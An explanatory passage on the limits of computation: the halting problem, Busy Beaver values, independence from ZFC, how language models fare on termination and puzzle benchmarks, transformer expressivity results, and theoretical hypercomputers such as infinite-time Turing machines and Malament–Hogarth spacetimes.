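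The proof shows that the 744-state machine never halts, and neither does any program that carries out an equivalent search, including endless trivial variants that add a few wasted steps. Alpöge also proved the corresponding statement for a wider family called Dirichlet L-functions, so machines that search for misplaced zeros of those functions never halt either. But the proof provides no procedure for determining whether an arbitrary program halts, and it leaves the 25-state Goldbach machine unsettled. It is strong evidence that people working with AI can settle instances that mathematicians had failed to settle for more than 160 years, but not that any AI can settle every instance.

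### The Busy Beaver function

In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó introduced a function that shows how hard instances of the halting problem get as programs grow. The nth Busy Beaver number, BB(n), is the largest number of steps that a Turing machine with n states and two symbols can take before halting, if it starts on a blank tape. Machines that run forever are excluded. The first four values are 1, 6, 21 and 107.

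Anyone who knew BB(n) could find out whether an n-state machine halts from a blank tape by running it for BB(n) steps, because a machine still running after that will never halt. An algorithm that computed BB(n) for every n could therefore do this for every machine. It could also decide whether a machine halts on a given input, because we can add states that first write the input on the tape. That is the halting problem, which no algorithm can decide, so no algorithm can compute BB(n) for every n.

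BB also eventually overtakes every function that an algorithm can compute, as Computational Complexity's *The New Lower Bound on Busy Beaver of 6* (2025) notes. The proof takes four steps:

1. Choose any computable function f, however fast it grows.
2. For each n, build a machine that writes n in binary on its blank tape, computes f(n), counts up to f(n) and halts. Writing n takes about one state per binary digit, or roughly log₂ n states. The rest of the machine is the same for every n, so it has a fixed number of states, c.
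3. This machine has about log₂ n + c states and runs for more than f(n) steps before halting. So BB(log₂ n + c) is greater than f(n).
4. Once n is large enough, log₂ n + c is smaller than n. Adding states never lowers the record, so BB(n) is greater than f(n) too.

If c is 1,000, for example, BB(n) exceeds f(n) from about n = 1,010 onward.

### How a finite set of cases was settled

Each value of BB is a finite problem, because only finitely many machines have a given number of states. There are 16,679,880,978,201 machines with five states. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found one that halts after 47,176,870 steps. To prove that this was the maximum, somebody had to show that every five-state machine still running after that many steps would run forever. Allen Brady, who had proved the value of BB(4), predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove this.

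An online group called the bbchallenge Collaboration did it in 2024. Most of its contributors had no academic affiliation, and some were anonymous. Blanchard and colleagues describe how the proof first reduces the list to 181,385,789 machines. It fills in an instruction only when a run needs it, so machines that differ only in instructions they never use count as one.

The proof then tests the machines with a series of "deciders", programs that each recognise certain kinds of halting or endless behaviour. Most of the deciders look for a set of configurations that includes the starting one, includes no halting one, and is one the machine can never leave. For example, a machine that writes a 1 on every blank square and moves right always has blank tape ahead of it, so it keeps repeating the same instruction. The configurations with blank tape ahead form such a set, which proves that the machine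 runs forever.

All the deciders failed on thirteen machines, which needed individual proofs. One of them falls into a repeating pattern only after more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps, so nobody could have found the pattern by watching it run. The proof for another is almost 7,000 lines long. The proof assistant Coq checked the entire argument, including that no machine was missing from the list, and confirmed that BB(5) = 47,176,870.

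The group has therefore solved the halting problem for every five-state machine started on a blank tape. A laptop can now tell whether any of them halts by running it for 47,176,870 steps. But thirteen machines needed individual proofs, so the deciders were far from a general method even for machines this small.

### Why six states are harder

There are about 6 × 10¹⁶ six-state machines. According to *BB(6)*, a page on the group's reference site, BusyBeaverWiki, 608 of them were still unsettled on 30 October 2026, counting equivalent machines as one. AI has helped with many of the recent cases, both by finding proofs and by writing them in a form that a computer can check.

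Even machines known to halt can run too long to simulate directly. In June 2025 a contributor known as mxdys proved a new lower bound for BB(6) and, as Quanta Magazine (2025) reported, broke that record nine days later. Mathematicians write 10↑↑k for a tower of k tens, each the exponent of the one below, so 10↑↑3 is a 1 followed by ten billion zeros. The current record machine runs for more than 10↑↑(10↑↑(10↑↑8.10)) steps. The height of that tower is itself a tower, whose height is a third tower about eight tens high. Researchers know that the machine halts because they proved rules that let them skip enormous numbers of steps at once.

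Antihydra, which the group identified in June 2024, is one of the unsettled machines. In effect, it starts with 8 and repeatedly multiplies by 3/2, rounding down, which gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135 and so on. It halts if the sequence so far ever contains more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. If odd and even numbers turn up about equally often, as heads and tails do, this becomes less and less likely as the sequence grows.

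Researchers therefore expect Antihydra to run forever, and BusyBeaverWiki calls it "probviously" non-halting. But the sequence isn't random, and no one has proved that its odd and even numbers stay roughly balanced. The question resembles the notoriously hard Collatz problem, which involves repeatedly halving even numbers and tripling odd ones and adding 1. An AI that answered "never halts" for Antihydra would very probably be right, but without a proof it would not have settled the case, because nobody could tell its answer from a good guess.

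### Independence is a different kind of limit

Antihydra either halts or it doesn't, but the axioms that mathematicians normally use might not be enough to prove which. They can't be enough for every machine. Suppose that an algorithm can list a set of axioms, and that these axioms prove only true statements about machines. Given any machine, a program can go through all the proofs from these axioms until it finds a proof that the machine halts or a proof that it never halts. If this search always succeeded, it would decide the halting problem. So for some machine, the axioms prove neither. That machine must run forever, because if it halted, a record of its run would be a proof that it halts. This is a version of the incompleteness theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel proved in 1931.

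The standard axioms of mathematics are called ZFC, short for Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice. Researchers can write down a specific machine whose behaviour ZFC cannot settle. The machine goes through all the proofs in ZFC and halts if it finds a proof that 0 = 1, so it runs forever exactly when ZFC is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that a consistent theory of this kind can't prove its own consistency, so ZFC can't prove that the machine runs forever. It also can't prove that the machine halts, provided that everything ZFC proves about machines is true.

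Yedidia and Aaronson built the first explicit machine of this general type in 2016, with 7,910 states. It used a different mathematical statement. Aaronson recalls in *Life, blogging, and the Busy Beaver function go on* that the result depended on the consistency of a theory stronger than ZFC. Later machines search directly for a contradiction, and by August 2025 the smallest had 432 states. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* lists four more records between 11 and 21 October 2026, with 335, 254, 230 and 215 states. ChatGPT helped find two of these machines, and Claude helped formalise the last three. The listed machines search proofs in ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice, but ZF and ZFC can prove that exactly the same machines never halt.

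If ZFC is sound, it cannot prove the value of BB(215). The 2024 proof of the value of BB(5) can be carried out in ZFC, so the first Busy Beaver number whose value ZFC cannot prove lies somewhere from BB(6) to BB(215). Aaronson conjectures that it comes no later than BB(20), but nobody has come close to proving this.

Logicians use "undecidable" both for problems that no algorithm solves and for statements that given axioms neither prove nor refute, so the two limits are easy to confuse. The halting problem is undecidable because no algorithm answers all its instances, whatever axioms anyone accepts. A statement about one machine, however, is independent only of particular axioms. For example, if we add the axiom "ZFC is consistent" to ZFC, we can immediately prove that the 215-state machine never halts. Whether that machine halts is also a decidable problem, because it has only one instance.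 If ZFC is consistent, a program that just prints "never halts" solves it.

Anyone who announces that an AI has "settled" a statement independent of ZFC should therefore state the further axiom it used and give a reason to believe that axiom. If the AI proved the statement from ZFC alone, the statement was not independent.

If someone had proved the Riemann hypothesis independent of ZFC before November 2026, they would also have shown that it was true. If it were false, the 744-state machine would halt, and the record of its run would disprove the hypothesis within ZFC. The same holds for Goldbach's conjecture and any other claim that a particular machine never halts.

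### Language models on everyday programs

Software engineers need to know whether the code they have just written can get stuck, and rarely need to settle Antihydra. In *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026) tested large language models on this task, using 2,328 C programs from the 2025 International Competition on Software Verification. The models had to determine whether each program stops on every possible input. About two thirds of the programs do.

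A model could answer "terminates", "does not terminate" or "unknown". With "does not terminate" it also had to supply a witness, a description of an infinite path through the program. In one example, a counter that starts somewhere between −5 and 5 eventually reaches 0, and the program then loops forever. The witness is a diagram of the program's states that contains this loop, and a separate program checks whether the loop is really possible. The competition scores each answer as follows:

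| Answer | Points |
|---|---|
| "Terminates", correct | +2 |
| "Does not terminate", correct, with a valid witness | +1 |
| "Does not terminate", correct, without a valid witness | 0 |
| "Unknown" | 0 |
| "Does not terminate", wrong | −16 |
| "Terminates", wrong | −32 |

The penalties are large because a user who trusts a wrong "terminates" may release software that hangs. One such mistake cancels 16 correct answers of the same kind, so answering "terminates" raises the expected score only if the answer has a more than 94% chance of being correct. The threshold is the same for "does not terminate" if the witness is certain to be valid, and higher if it isn't. To score well, a model must therefore estimate its chance of being correct accurately and answer "unknown" when that chance is too low.

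The language models rarely answered "unknown" unprompted. In single attempts, GPT-5 did so 0.5% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 0.3% of the time. Sultan and colleagues therefore generated 20 answers for each program, drew ten at random, and accepted a verdict only if all the drawn answers that gave a verdict agreed. They counted any disagreement as "unknown". Weaker models scored much higher under this method. Qwen3-32B, an open model, rose from 225 points to 2,895, and GPT-4o rose from −5,145 to 546. Most of this gain came from withholding unreliable answers, since the models themselves had not changed.

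Under this rule GPT-5 scored 3,520 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 3,448. Only PROTON, the specialised tool that had won the competition, scored higher. These scores are not adjusted for computing resources. The specialised tools ran under tight limits on time and memory, while each language model made many attempts at each program. The result is still impressive for general-purpose models that nobody had tuned for the task.

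The models were much worse at justifying their answers. GPT-5 gave a valid witness for 41.4% of its correct "does not terminate" verdicts, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so for 40.7%. Formatting explains little of this. All of GPT-5's witnesses were properly formed, but the checker rejected most of them because the paths they described were invalid. The competition's scoring also gives full marks for a correct "terminates" verdict without any proof. The high scores are therefore mainly evidence that the models' verdicts matched the known answers, and much weaker evidence that the models could prove them.

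That matters for programs whose correct verdict nobody knows yet. The competition could score the models only because it already had the correct verdict for each of the 2,328 programs, which excludes open cases such as Antihydra. The programs are also public, so some may have been in the models' training data. A high score on such a test shows that a company's AI is useful for ordinary code. But if a customer asks about a program outside the test and gets the verdict "does not terminate" without a valid witness, the customer can rely only on the model's track record.

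Both models date from 2025, and much stronger ones have replaced them. AI has since helped to produce complete formal proofs about machines that never halt, so the shortage of valid witnesses was probably a weakness of those two models rather than of AI in general.

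## What present AI systems can compute, and at what cost

Some weaknesses of language models, such as the shortage of valid witnesses in the termination test, may disappear with the next release, but others will remain in every release. Telling them apart requires knowing what such a model can compute at best, and which of its failures come from the problem rather than the model.

### The upper limit

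A language model is a program whose trained part is a finite list of numbers, called weights. To produce the next word, a chip multiplies, adds and compares numbers stored to a fixed precision. A person with the weights, enough paper and enough time could do the same arithmetic by hand and get the same word. A Turing machine can therefore reproduce everything the model does, so no language model can decide the halting problem.

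A larger model has more parameters, and training, which is a program running on ordinary chips, changes their values. Neither adds an operation that a Turing machine lacks. Running a thousand copies that exchange messages, or letting the model write and run code, doesn't add one either, because the whole system is still one program. Models usually choose each word partly at random, but a Turing machine can work through the possible choices and add up their probabilities, so randomness doesn't extend what they can compute. A web connection would extend it only if it gave the model access to a hypercomputer.

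This limit is very high, and it is the same for a language model as for a cheap laptop. Differences between AI systems show up well below it.

### One pass through a transformer

Nearly all language models are transformers, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists then pass through a series of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention gives every position a weighted average of information from other positions, and a further small calculation transforms the result. The model calculates the next token from the final list. Each pass uses the same number of layers whether the text has ten tokens or 100,000.

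*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys results on what transformers can compute. Most of them compare a transformer to a circuit, a network of simple gates with no loops. TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve using AND, OR, NOT and majority gates. A majority gate outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1. Any gate except NOT may have any number of inputs, so one majority gate can determine whether most of a million voters said yes. "Constant depth" means that the longest path through the circuit stays the same length as the input grows. "Polynomial size" means that the number of gates grows no faster than a polynomial in the length of the input.

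A single pass through a transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰. The proof replaces the arithmetic in each layer with a small circuit and joins the circuits together. Averaging over the whole text requires majority gates, and the combined circuit has a fixed depth because the number of layers is fixed. The proof assumes that the number of bits in each stored number grows no faster than the logarithm of the text's length. If the number of bits is fixed, the model can't spread its attention evenly over a long text, and a single pass can solve only problems that fixed-depth circuits without majority gates can solve.

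Some easy problems appear to need more depth because each step depends on the one before. Examples are tracking five cups through a long series of swaps and deciding whether a chain of links leads from one web page to another. But nobody has proved that TC⁰ differs from P, so the claim that one pass can't solve these problems rests on conjectures, as the claims about 3SUM did until October 2026.

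### What written reasoning adds

A model can get around the fixed depth by writing down intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought. Each new token becomes part of the input to the next pass, so the calculation gets deeper with every token. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much this adds for an input of length n:

| Intermediate tokens | What a transformer can solve |
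|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most what a Turing machine can solve with about log n squares of working memory |
| About n | Any task for a machine with finitely many states, such as tracking the cups, but nothing that needs much more than n² time |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |

To prove that polynomially many tokens are enough for everything in P, they showed how a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, writing one token for each of the machine's steps. The token records the new state, the symbol written and the direction of the move. The transformer has no tape, so it has to work out from these records which symbol the machine is now scanning:

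1. Add up all the moves so far to find the machine's current square.
2. Find the most recent step at which the machine was on that square.
3. Read off the symbol that it wrote there. If it has never been there, the square still holds its original symbol.

Merrill and Sabharwal's construction uses an idealised kind of attention that averages equally over the positions it selects, and slightly changes two other parts of the standard design. Kolaitis and Sengupta report a 2026 proof that transformers with softmax attention, the kind real models use, can also imitate any Turing machine. More importantly, these theorems show only that suitable weights exist. Training may not produce them, so a real model can fall far short of what its design allows.

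If P differs from NP, no transformer that writes only polynomially many tokens can answer every satisfiability question correctly. A polynomial number of tokens can still be large, and Merrill and Sabharwal note that running a large model polynomially many times is probably impractical.

### Unlimited steps and limited memory

With no limit on the number of steps, a transformer can imitate any Turing machine, but it needs somewhere to store the tape, and a real model can process only a limited length of text at once, called its context window. An earlier construction by the computer scientist Dale Schuurmans added an external memory. In *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) removed the need for one. Their window slides along a text while the model adds tokens at the end, and the tokens that the window hasn't reached yet serve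 as the memory.

This arrangement matches an old model of computation called a Lag system, which repeatedly looks at the first few symbols of a string, deletes the first one and adds new symbols at the end. Schuurmans and colleagues proved that a Lag system with 2,027 rules can imitate a universal Turing machine, then found a prompt that made Gemini 1.5 Pro apply every rule correctly. Checking 2,027 cases was enough because they had the model always choose its most probable token, which makes its output predictable. Also in 2024, Ruizhong Qiu and colleagues proved that a single transformer can compute any computable function given the right prompt.

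Later work has reduced what such a transformer needs. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025) proves that a fixed number of weights with fixed precision is enough for Turing completeness. The context window then serves as the Turing machine's memory, so a transformer with a window of a given length can solve the same problems as a Turing machine with a proportional amount of tape. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes a version in which the precision of the attention weights grows only with the logarithm of the logarithm of the running time. For 10²⁴ steps, that double logarithm is about 6.

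Models can also do some of their reasoning without writing it down, by running the same layers several times before producing each token. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) proves that, within certain limits, repeating the layers L times makes both the window and the chain of thought about L times shorter. The repetitions replace the computation that the missing tokens would have done, so this hidden reasoning doesn't let models solve any new problems.

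*On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) seems to contradict these results. It proves that no single transformer with fixed precision can reproduce most Turing machines on inputs of unlimited length, and it treats the earlier constructions as covering only inputs of bounded length. The disagreement seems to be about what can grow without making it a different model. The 2025 theorem keeps the weights fixed but lets the context window grow as long as the task requires. That seems a fair comparison with a Turing machine, which also gets as much tape as it needs. A product with a fixed window and no other storage is closer to the one-gigabyte computer, whose halting problem is decidable in principle.

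### Do these systems handle only tractable problems?

Any task a present AI system has finished took a feasible amount of computation, so in one sense these systems handle only tractable problems. A model does roughly two arithmetic operations per active weight for each token, so one with a trillion active weights does about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations to write a million tokens. Trying every true/false assignment to a formula with 100 variables would take about 10³⁰ attempts. If the model finds an assignment that makes such a formula true, it did so without trying them all.

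A model may still solve some instances of an intractable problem. A problem is outside P if every algorithm for it is slow on some inputs, even if those inputs are rare. Typical cases may be much easier than these worst cases.

SAT solvers, which contain no neural network, have exploited this for decades. Suppose a formula begins like this and continues in the same way for 1,000 variables:

a and (not-a or b) and (not-b or c) and (not-c or d) …

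There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ settings, but a solver needs only about 1,000 steps because the formula requires a to be true, which forces b to be true, which forces c, and so on. Engineering formulas contain many such chains. When nothing is forced, the solver guesses. If a guess leads to a contradiction, the solver works out which choices caused it and adds a bracket that rules out that combination.

How hard a formula is also depends on the method used to solve it. For example, a formula can be written that is true only if eleven pigeons fit into ten holes with no two sharing. In 1985 Armin Haken proved that, as the numbers of pigeons and holes grow, the kind of reasoning these solvers use needs exponentially many steps to refute such formulas. A person can refute them at once by counting the pigeons and the holes. An AI that notices hidden structure like this can also answer questions that are too hard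 for a solver, but this doesn't give it a fast method for formulas without such structure.

A formula's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to solve. Among random formulas with three terms per bracket, the hardest have a little over four brackets for each variable. Almost any sensible search finds a solution when there are far fewer brackets, and the search runs into contradictions early when there are far more.

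Sometimes an approximate answer is good enough. In Blocks World, a standard planning puzzle, the player rearranges stacks of blocks one block at a time. Finding the shortest solution is NP-hard. But if the table has enough room, the player can put every misplaced block on it and then build the required stacks. This moves each misplaced block at most twice, and every solution has to move it at least once, so the result is at most twice as long as the shortest solution. Approximation doesn't always help, as the Unique Games result shows.

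A model can also guess repeatedly if a program checks its guesses. Suppose each attempt has a one in a thousand chance of being right. After 5,000 independent attempts, the chance that at least one is right is over 99%, and the checker will find it. Proof search with Lean works this way. But if the chance of success halves with each additional variable, the number of attempts needed doubles each time, and the search is exponential again. The method also can't confirm that a formula has no solution, because failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists.

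### The Tower of Hanoi experiment

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, the best-known test of how reasoning models perform as problems grow. They used four puzzles whose size they could vary. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution has 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The researchers ran each model 25 times at each size, allowed up to 64,000 tokens for models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, and checked every move with a simulator.

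Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves. With eight disks, which take 255 moves, the models mostly failed, and their first wrong move was typically around move 40 or 50. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles and failed with nine disks. Giving the models the solution algorithm made almost no difference. As the puzzles neared the size at which the models failed, the models also wrote less reasoning, although they had tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models lacked generalisable reasoning.

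Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the experiment in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply that credits Claude Opus with most of the writing. At about ten tokens per move, 64,000 tokens are enough for a Tower of Hanoi with at most 12 or 13 disks. Some models wrote that they were stopping to keep the answer short. In another puzzle, River Crossing, pairs of people cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. The test included cases with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which are impossible to solve. Lawsen also asked several models for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. Nearly all the programs were correct and took fewer than 5,000 tokens, though this was a small preliminary test.

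Lawsen was right about the impossible puzzles and the largest towers, and Shojaee and colleagues removed both from a revised version. But the output limit doesn't explain a wrong move 40 moves into an eight-disk puzzle, and the models were already failing at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. In the revised version, Shojaee and colleagues also defend the ban on code. They argue that programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data. The ban is reasonable for testing whether a model can carry out a long procedure unaided, but it makes the test a poor guide to what an AI system with a computer can solve.

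Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. In Tower of Hanoi, they removed the output limit by asking for only a few moves at a time, but the model still began to fail at around eight disks. In River Crossing, they tested only solvable cases, and the model reliably solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, which allow very few valid sequences of moves.

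The length of the Tower of Hanoi's solution grows exponentially with the number of disks, but a simple rule gives each move without any search, so the puzzle isn't hard in the way satisfiability is. Failing at eight disks is like making a mistake while copying a long column of figures.

### Small errors in long calculations

In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine kinds of puzzle, among them satisfiability and Sudoku. Accuracy was high on small puzzles and often fell by more than half beyond some size. The researchers had predicted that genuine algorithmic reasoning would get worse only gradually, so they argue that a sudden collapse suggests a model never had a real method.

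That prediction is doubtful, because a correct method carried out with occasional errors produces the same pattern. If each move in the Tower of Hanoi is right 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of a perfect solution is 94% with six disks, 36% with ten and under 2% with twelve.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that treating errors as independent doesn't fit the data well. They propose that small inaccuracies in attention add up over a long text until they tip the model into choosing a wrong token. Their formula for accuracy has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate r and the number of directions in which an error can plausibly go. With two directions, the accuracy on a task of length c is

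1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

If r is 0.0001, for example, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at length 100, and 6% at length 400. The formula closely fitted most of the results from about 200,000 prompts covering eight tasks and three models, though it failed completely in one case. So a sharp fall in accuracy doesn't show that a model lacks a method.

If slips are the problem, error correction should help, and it does. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, using the small model GPT-4.1-mini. They gave the model the strategy and asked for one move at a time, each in a fresh call. They discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, and repeated each question until one answer was three votes ahead. If a single answer is right with probability p and there is only one competing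 wrong answer, a lead of k votes picks the right one with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

For p = 0.999 and k = 3, the chance of a wrong move is about one in a billion, so a million moves in a row will very probably all be right.

Voting works only if the errors differ from one attempt to the next. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tested models on Checkers Jumping, in which two rows of n pieces swap places in (n + 1)² − 1 moves. On a few moves, the models gave the same wrong answer most of the time, so more votes did not correct it. With voting, GPT-5.2 solved 96% of the puzzles with 16 pieces a side but none with 15, although the smaller puzzle takes fewer moves. When they had the model predict eight moves ahead and combined the overlapping predictions, it solved every puzzle with 15 pieces a side and 80% of those with 17. Different models got stuck on different moves, which is further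 evidence that the difficulty came from the models rather than from the puzzle.

### Telling the two kinds of failure apart

The clearest way to tell whether a model fails because of its own limits or because a problem needs too much computation is to test it, with and without a computer, on a problem known to need little. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) reports such a test of two recent models, Sol 5.6 and Opus 4.8. The model has to find the next term in a hidden formula made up of many terms. Each term names three of twelve switches and, when active, reverses the output if all three are on. The model receives the terms found so far and 32 examples of settings and outputs. A random guess has a 1 in 220 chance of being right.

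| Terms already known | Code allowed? | Sol 5.6 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | No | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| 15 | Yes | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | No | 3 of 100 | 3 of 100 |
| 127 | Yes | 50 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | No | 1 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| 255 | Yes | 44 of 50 | 49 of 50 |

Four of Sol's six failures in the 255-term test with code were server errors. A simple program can work out the effect of the 255 known terms on each example and then try all 220 possible next terms. This takes about 15,000 small checks, which a laptop can do in well under a second. The amount of computation needed therefore can't explain why the models failed without code.

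The improvement came from running the code. In a further test on two smaller models, Koplow and colleagues left a successful program in the conversation but no longer let the models run it. On the next step, both models scored below 1%, even with three chances to revise their answers.

A customer who sees an AI fail as a problem grows should ask whether the instance has a solution, whether the answer fits within the output limit, and whether a known program would solve it quickly. If such a program exists, the failure comes from the model or the test, and tools or a better model may fix it. If no fast method is known, as for large random satisfiability problems at the hardest ratio of clauses to variables, a model that can run code may still have only a slow program to run.

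## Machines that would take infinitely many steps

Running a program on an ordinary computer can confirm that it stops, but no finite wait is long enough to confirm that it never stops. A machine that completed infinitely many steps in finite time would remove this difficulty. Researchers have tried to design one by speeding up the computer, slowing time for the person waiting for the answer, and sending the answer back in time.

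### The accelerating machine

An accelerating Turing machine takes its first step in half a second, its second in a quarter of a second, its third in an eighth, and so on. Since 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, it has taken infinitely many steps by the end of one second. The mathematician Hermann Weyl discussed the idea in 1927, nine years before Turing's paper. Such a machine could decide whether any ordinary program halts:

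1. Write 0 on a reserved square of the tape.
2. Imitate the program one step at a time.
3. If the program stops, change the 0 to a 1.
4. When the second is over, look at the reserved square. A 1 means that the program halts, and a 0 means that it never does.

The last instruction is the doubtful one. The philosopher Oron Shagrir points out that a Turing machine's program fixes its state at every moment before the second is over, but not at the end, because there is no last step whose instruction could produce the final state. That seems harmless for the reserved square, which changes at most once and could keep its value, but other squares may never settle on a value.

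The philosopher James Thomson described the problem in 1954 with a lamp that is on for half a minute, off for a quarter, on for an eighth, and so on. Is it on or off after one minute? Each time the lamp is turned on before then, it is later turned off, and each time it is turned off, it is later turned on, so its history doesn't determine the answer. Charles Chihara argued in 1965 that completing a process with no last step is unintelligible. But the lamp example shows only that the description is incomplete, and we can complete it by adding a rule for the lamp's state at one minute.

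Any such rule needs care, because something that is true after every step may be false at the end. In *Infinite Time Turing Machines*, a survey of computations with infinitely many steps, Hamkins imagines someone who owns infinitely many dollar bills, numbered 1, 3, 5 and so on. The Devil repeatedly buys the owner's lowest-numbered bill and pays with two higher-numbered ones. The owner gains a bill in every exchange. But in the nth exchange the Devil takes bill n and never gives it back, so after infinitely many exchanges the owner has no bills left.

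Physics rules out the simplest version of the machine. If the squares are a millimetre apart, the head has to move faster than light by the 39th step. With smaller parts, the head would reach that limit at a later step. The 144th step would take less than the Planck time, about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds, and physicists don't expect present theories to work on that scale.

### Infinite-time Turing machines

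The rule for the end came from Jeffrey Kidder, who defined the infinite-time Turing machine in 1989. Hamkins and Lewis, in *Infinite Time Turing Machines*, an earlier and more technical paper with the same title, developed the theory. They number the steps with ordinals, which continue the whole numbers past infinity. After 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on comes ω, then ω + 1, ω + 2 and eventually ω + ω. At most stages the machine works like any Turing machine. At ω, and at every other stage with no stage immediately before it, it does the following:

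- The head returns to the first square.
- The machine enters a special "limit" state.
- Each square that has settled on a 0 or a 1 keeps that value, and each square that has gone on changing for ever gets a 1.

Under this rule, Thomson's lamp ends up on. Hamkins notes that a rule giving 0 in such cases would produce equally powerful machines.

The rule also lets an infinite-time machine use a square like the lamp to decide whether a program halts on every input, which even a halting oracle can't decide. The square serves as a flag and starts at 0. The machine runs the program on input 0 and, if the program halts, changes the flag to 1 and back to 0. It then does the same for input 1, input 2 and so on. If the program halts on every input, the flag changes infinitely often, so the rule sets it to 1 at stage ω. If the program runs for ever on some input, the machine gets stuck on that input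 and the flag is still 0 at stage ω.

In *Infinite time Turing machines*, Hamkins and Lewis prove that these machines can decide the truth of any statement of arithmetic. *Infinite time Turing machines and an application to the hierarchy of equivalence* (2011) notes that the problems in the arithmetical hierarchy are exactly those the machines can decide within some limit below ω² steps that holds for all inputs. Each of these problems therefore needs only a fixed, finite number of infinite stretches of computation, whatever the input.

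With more time, the machines can solve problems beyond arithmetic. Their input can be infinite, such as a table that records which of every two whole numbers comes first in some ordering. Hamkins and Lewis show how to decide whether the ordering is a well-order, meaning that every non-empty collection of its members has a first one. The usual order 0, 1, 2, … is a well-order, but its reverse is not. The machine searches for the first member by keeping the earliest one found so far and flashing a flag from 0 to 1 and back whenever it finds an earlier one. If the flag shows 1 at the next limit stage, the candidates kept changing and there is no first member. Otherwise the machine erases the first member and repeats the search on the rest. If it eventually erases everything, the ordering is a well-order. This problem lies above every level of the arithmetical hierarchy because its definition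 ranges over all infinite collections of numbers, and definitions in arithmetic can range only over numbers.

Infinite-time machines cannot decide their own halting problems, for the same reason that no other kind of machine can. Hamkins and Lewis say they are studying what is mathematically possible, not what anyone could build. Their theorems make the idea of a completed infinite computation precise, which refutes the charge that it is unintelligible, but they give no reason to think a physical process could carry one out.

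### A computer with endless time

Because of relativity, the computer may not need to speed up. Two clocks that separate and meet again can record different amounts of time, depending on how each moved and the gravity it passed through. The computer could therefore run at an ordinary speed for ever, as long as the person waiting for it ages by only a finite amount.

In 1990 the philosopher Itamar Pitowsky proposed a way to learn the result of an endless search in a finite time. In Hamkins's version, a mathematician flies round the Earth in a rocket, faster and faster, while successive generations of graduate students on the ground look for a counterexample to some conjecture and send a radio signal if they find one. If the rocket approaches the speed of light quickly enough, an infinite time passes on Earth during a finite time on board. But the rocket's acceleration has to grow without limit,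 which would crush everyone in it.

David Malament and Mark Hogarth looked instead for spacetimes whose shape would let an observer learn the outcome of an endless computation. A Malament–Hogarth spacetime contains a path that takes infinitely long to travel and an event that a signal can reach from every point on that path. A computer travels along the endless path, and an observer reaches the event after a finite time. If the computer signals only when a program halts, an observer who reaches the event without receiving a signal knows that the program never halts.

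Some well-known solutions of Einstein's equations have this property. In 2002 Etesi and Németi, in *Non-Turing computations via Malament-Hogarth space-times*, chose the solution for a rotating black hole, because astronomers have good evidence that such objects exist. A black hole's outer horizon is the surface from behind which nothing can return. A rotating black hole also has an inner horizon, and an observer who reaches it can have received signals from the whole infinite future of the universe outside. The procedure is as follows:

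1. The observer and the computer start together outside the black hole, each with a copy of the program.
2. The computer stays in a circular orbit and runs the program. If the program stops, it sends a short coded signal into the hole.
3. The observer falls in, on a path chosen to miss the singularity, and reaches the inner horizon after a finite time.
4. If a signal arrives, the observer works out from its arrival time which step the computer had reached, and reruns the program that far to check that the signal is genuine.
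5. If no genuine signal has arrived by the inner horizon, the observer concludes that the program never stops.

The observer and the computer both travel in free fall, so neither experiences any acceleration. A black hole that doesn't rotate and has no electric charge won't work, because the observer hits the singularity too soon and signals sent after a certain time never reach the observer. Even with a rotating black hole, the observer can't come back out to tell anyone the answer. The observer takes the absence of a signal to mean that the program never halts, and would draw the same conclusion if the computer broke down.

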